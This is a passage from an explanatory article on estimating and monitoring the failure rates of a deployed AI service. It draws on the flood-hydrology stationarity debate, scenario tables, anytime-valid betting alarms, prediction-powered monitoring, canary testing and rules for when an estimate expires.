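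|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 weeks | 6% | 9% |
| 1 | 17 weeks | 17% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 37 weeks | 37% | 52% |

Estimating the rate of rare failures requires a longer window of deployment history than estimating the rate of common ones, and even the best window gives a poor estimate. An operator who uses the last month of data for common failures may need most of a year for rare, serious ones.

Estimating the share of each use separately from its failure rate avoids part of this compromise. Shares need little data: 10,000 recent conversations can measure a 20% share to within about 0.4 percentage points. The operator can take the shares from last week and the failure rates within each use from a much longer period, if the model and safeguards stayed the same throughout. If they changed, the operator can rerun the current model on the older prefixes.

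### The hydrologists' dispute

Operators could go further and fit a trend, so that the simulated years reflect where the failure rate is heading. Flood researchers have argued for years about whether this is wise. Their traditional methods assume stationarity, which means that floods vary from year to year but their probabilities stay the same. Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008) argued in *Stationarity is dead* that climate change had made stationarity untenable as the default assumption for planning dams and water supplies.

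Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015), in *Stationarity is undead*, replied that models whose probabilities change over time could be worse than stationary ones. They re-examined three published examples of rivers in the United States, this time calculating the uncertainty in the results. A nonstationary model has more parameters to estimate, and it assumes that the fitted pattern of change will continue for the whole life of the dam. Choosing that pattern because it fits the record, without a known cause, adds more uncertainty. The predictions may then be no more credible than those of a stationary model, and a wrongly chosen pattern can lead to physically impossible results. In such cases, Serinaldi and Kilsby would keep the stationary model and report wider uncertainty.

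When failures are rare, fitting a trend can make a forecast less accurate. Suppose an AI service records about five failures a month for a year, and the operator wants to forecast the average for the following year. If the true rate is constant, a forecast of no change has a standard error of 13%. Extending a straight line fitted to the 12 months raises the standard error to 47%, because a small error in the slope has a larger effect further ahead. The line gives a smaller error on average only if the true rate changes by more than about 45% from one year to the next. With 50 failures a month, a change of about 14% is enough.

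Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015), in *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"*, accepted that extra parameters make estimates more variable, but questioned whether planners should ignore a change because it is hard to quantify. Failing to find a trend in a short, noisy record is weak evidence that none exists, and missing a real trend can be disastrous. They wanted to combine the record with climate physics and expert judgement, and had never proposed fitting trends to the record alone. They also noted that critics who recommend wider uncertainty for the future already admit that the probabilities change.

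The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. In *Climate is changing, everything is flowing, stationarity is immortal*, Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015) would model a change over time if they knew how it had unfolded, for example from records of how much of a river basin had become urban. Without such information, they would treat the changing quantity as random. Under this approach, an AI operator would usually model the growth of agent tasks, because the traffic log records it, but would treat next year's supply of jailbreaks as random.

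A large test supports this caution. *Predicting nonstationary flood frequencies* (Luke, Vrugt and colleagues, 2017) fitted models to the first half of 1,250 American river records and compared their predictions with the second half. Overall, the stationary model, which assumes no trend, did best. Extending a fitted trend into the future rarely helped, even where the trend continued. But where people had physically altered the river basin, the best predictions came from a model that followed the trend to the end of the first half and then held its last values constant. An operator does much the same by applying the latest traffic shares to the coming year without extending their growth.

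Flood researchers now also simulate future conditions directly. In *Doing flood frequency hydrology in a non-stationary climate* (2026), a post on the European Geosciences Union's blog, Sergiy Vorogushyn describes a weather generator that uses air circulation and temperature from climate models. It produces several thousand alternative years of weather for one future state of the climate, and a river model simulates the resulting floods. Vorogushyn writes that the method's robustness still needs thorough evaluation.

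### Several futures instead of one

Before estimating a failure rate, an operator can write down the conditions the estimate will assume. The list should cover the model version, system prompt, tools, permissions, safeguards, user groups and the share of usage that each type of use makes up. Without this list, nobody can tell later whether the estimate still applies.

The operator then changes the conditions most likely to move and runs the generator separately for each combination. For the service with chat and agent tasks, nine futures give these totals per billion conversations:

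| Agent tasks' share | Agent failure rate halves | Stays the same | Doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 345 | 595 | 1,095 |
| 20% | 1,080 | 2,080 | 4,080 |
| 40% | 2,060 | 4,060 | 8,060 |

The highest total is 23 times the lowest. Averaging the totals would require a probability for each future, and the operator may have no basis for choosing those probabilities. Milly and colleagues suggest that planners can also use extreme scenarios, without assigning them probabilities, to find weaknesses they would want to fix in any case. If 8,060 failures would overwhelm the staff who handle them, the operator can limit the growth of agent tasks until the failure rate falls.

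Past data can show whether the range is wide enough. Holding back the latest part of the record gives one test. For several, the operator can make a forecast as of the end of each past month, using only what was known then, and score it against what followed. The record has to be split by date, not at random. The time between forecast and outcome should also match the intended use. A four-month record can test forecasts one or two months ahead, but it can't show how good a forecast for the next year will be.

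### An alarm that allows constant checking

Once the estimate is in use, the operator will want to know quickly if the real failure rate exceeds it. Ordinary significance tests are unsuitable for this because each new look at the data is another chance of a false alarm. An operator who runs a separate test every week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

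Anytime-valid methods keep the total chance below a chosen limit however often the operator looks. The version in Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, works like a bet against the claim that the failure rate is at most ε. The bettor starts with a stake of 1. After t replies the stake has become

Mₜ = (1 + λ(z₁ − ε)) × … × (1 + λ(zₜ − ε)),

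where zᵢ is 1 if reply i is a failure and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bet. The bettor may change λ along the way, but only on the basis of earlier replies. If the claim is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the stake doesn't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. With δ = 5%, the alarm sounds at 20.

Suppose ε is one in 100,000 and λ is 1. Each failure roughly doubles the stake, and 100,000 replies without a failure shrink it to 37% of its value. Six failures in the first 100,000 replies would bring the stake to about 24, enough to trigger an alarm. The alarm would take roughly 800,000 replies on average if the true failure rate doubled to two in 100,000, and about 55,000 if the rate rose tenfold.

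The guarantee needs no assumption about how the traffic changes, but a long quiet period leaves the stake so small that the alarm responds slowly. After a million clean replies, detecting a doubling of the failure rate would take about 3.4 million more replies. Restarting the bet every month avoids this, but the operator then has to raise the alarm level from 20 to 240 to keep the yearly chance of a false alarm at 5%. Timans and colleagues also point out that the guarantee applies to each monitor separately. An operator who tracks 20 categories of failure and wants a 5% limit overall needs an alarm level of 400 for each. Timans and colleagues ran their tests on outlier detection and on predicting sets of possible answers, where errors are far more common than serious chatbot failures.

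The method also requires labels showing which replies failed. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the labelling work with prediction-powered inference, which corrects machine-made labels using a few true ones. At each step of their main experiments, they had one true label and 15 machine-made ones. They monitored a small language model answering questions, and from step 200 they added questions it couldn't answer. Its average error passed the allowed level at step 280. Their alarm sounded at about step 500, compared with 530 when they used only the true labels. When GPT-4.1 supplied the machine-made labels, it sounded at about step 450.

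These gains are modest, and the experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm by default. But some true labels seem necessary. In a test with images, Zhang and colleagues also tried a method from *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) that uses no true labels, and it raised no alarm.

Zhang and colleagues monitor the average failure rate since launch, which is better for detecting gradual than sudden deterioration. If a service ran at half its allowed failure rate for a year and then jumped to double the allowed rate, the average would take six months to reach the allowed rate. The betting method responds more directly to recent failures, especially if it is restarted regularly.

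An alarm should respond to failures rather than to changes in usage. Usage often changes harmlessly, such as when students go on holiday. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) makes this distinction for governance, where a harmless shift should not trigger a costly intervention.

An operator can test whether a new model is responsible for a rise in failures by giving it to a random group of users while the rest keep the old one, which is called canary testing. Holidays, news and trends affect both groups, so if a tenth of users have the new model and it is no worse, it should account for about a tenth of the failures, even if the total changes. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) provides sequential tests for comparing the two groups' failure counts.

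### When an estimate expires

The operator should decide in advance which events will end an estimate's validity, because it is tempting to keep a reassuring figure.

| Event | What the operator does |
|---|---|
| A use's share leaves the simulated range | Reweights the old results |
| New model, system prompt or safeguard | Reruns the system on recent prefixes |
| New tool, permission or group of users | Withdraws the estimate for that use and runs a pilot |
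| A new attack succeeds and spreads | Withdraws the estimate until a tested fix is in place |
| The monitor raises an alarm | Withdraws the estimate until the cause is known |
| The longest tested forecasting period ends | Fits and tests the generator again |

The last rule applies even if nothing seems to have changed, since some drift goes unnoticed.

A pilot can give an upper bound on failures from a new tool. After 100,000 uses without a failure, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of three failures per 100,000 uses. If the tool then appears in 2% of conversations, it could add up to 600 failures per billion conversations. The operator can limit the possible failures by restricting the tool's use at first and expanding it as uses without a failure accumulate. A pilot is much less informative about attackers, who study the released product and share whatever works, so an attack absent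 from the pilot could be common a week after someone publishes it.

Safety engineers have similar rules for products with a good service record. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) requires that a component's earlier environment be typical of its new use, and that its owners have recorded all its time in service. It cites as a warning the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Earlier models had hardware safety locks that masked software faults, but the Therac-25 relied on software instead. The paper concludes that after a change to the system itself, past experience may not justify even the lowest standard safety level.
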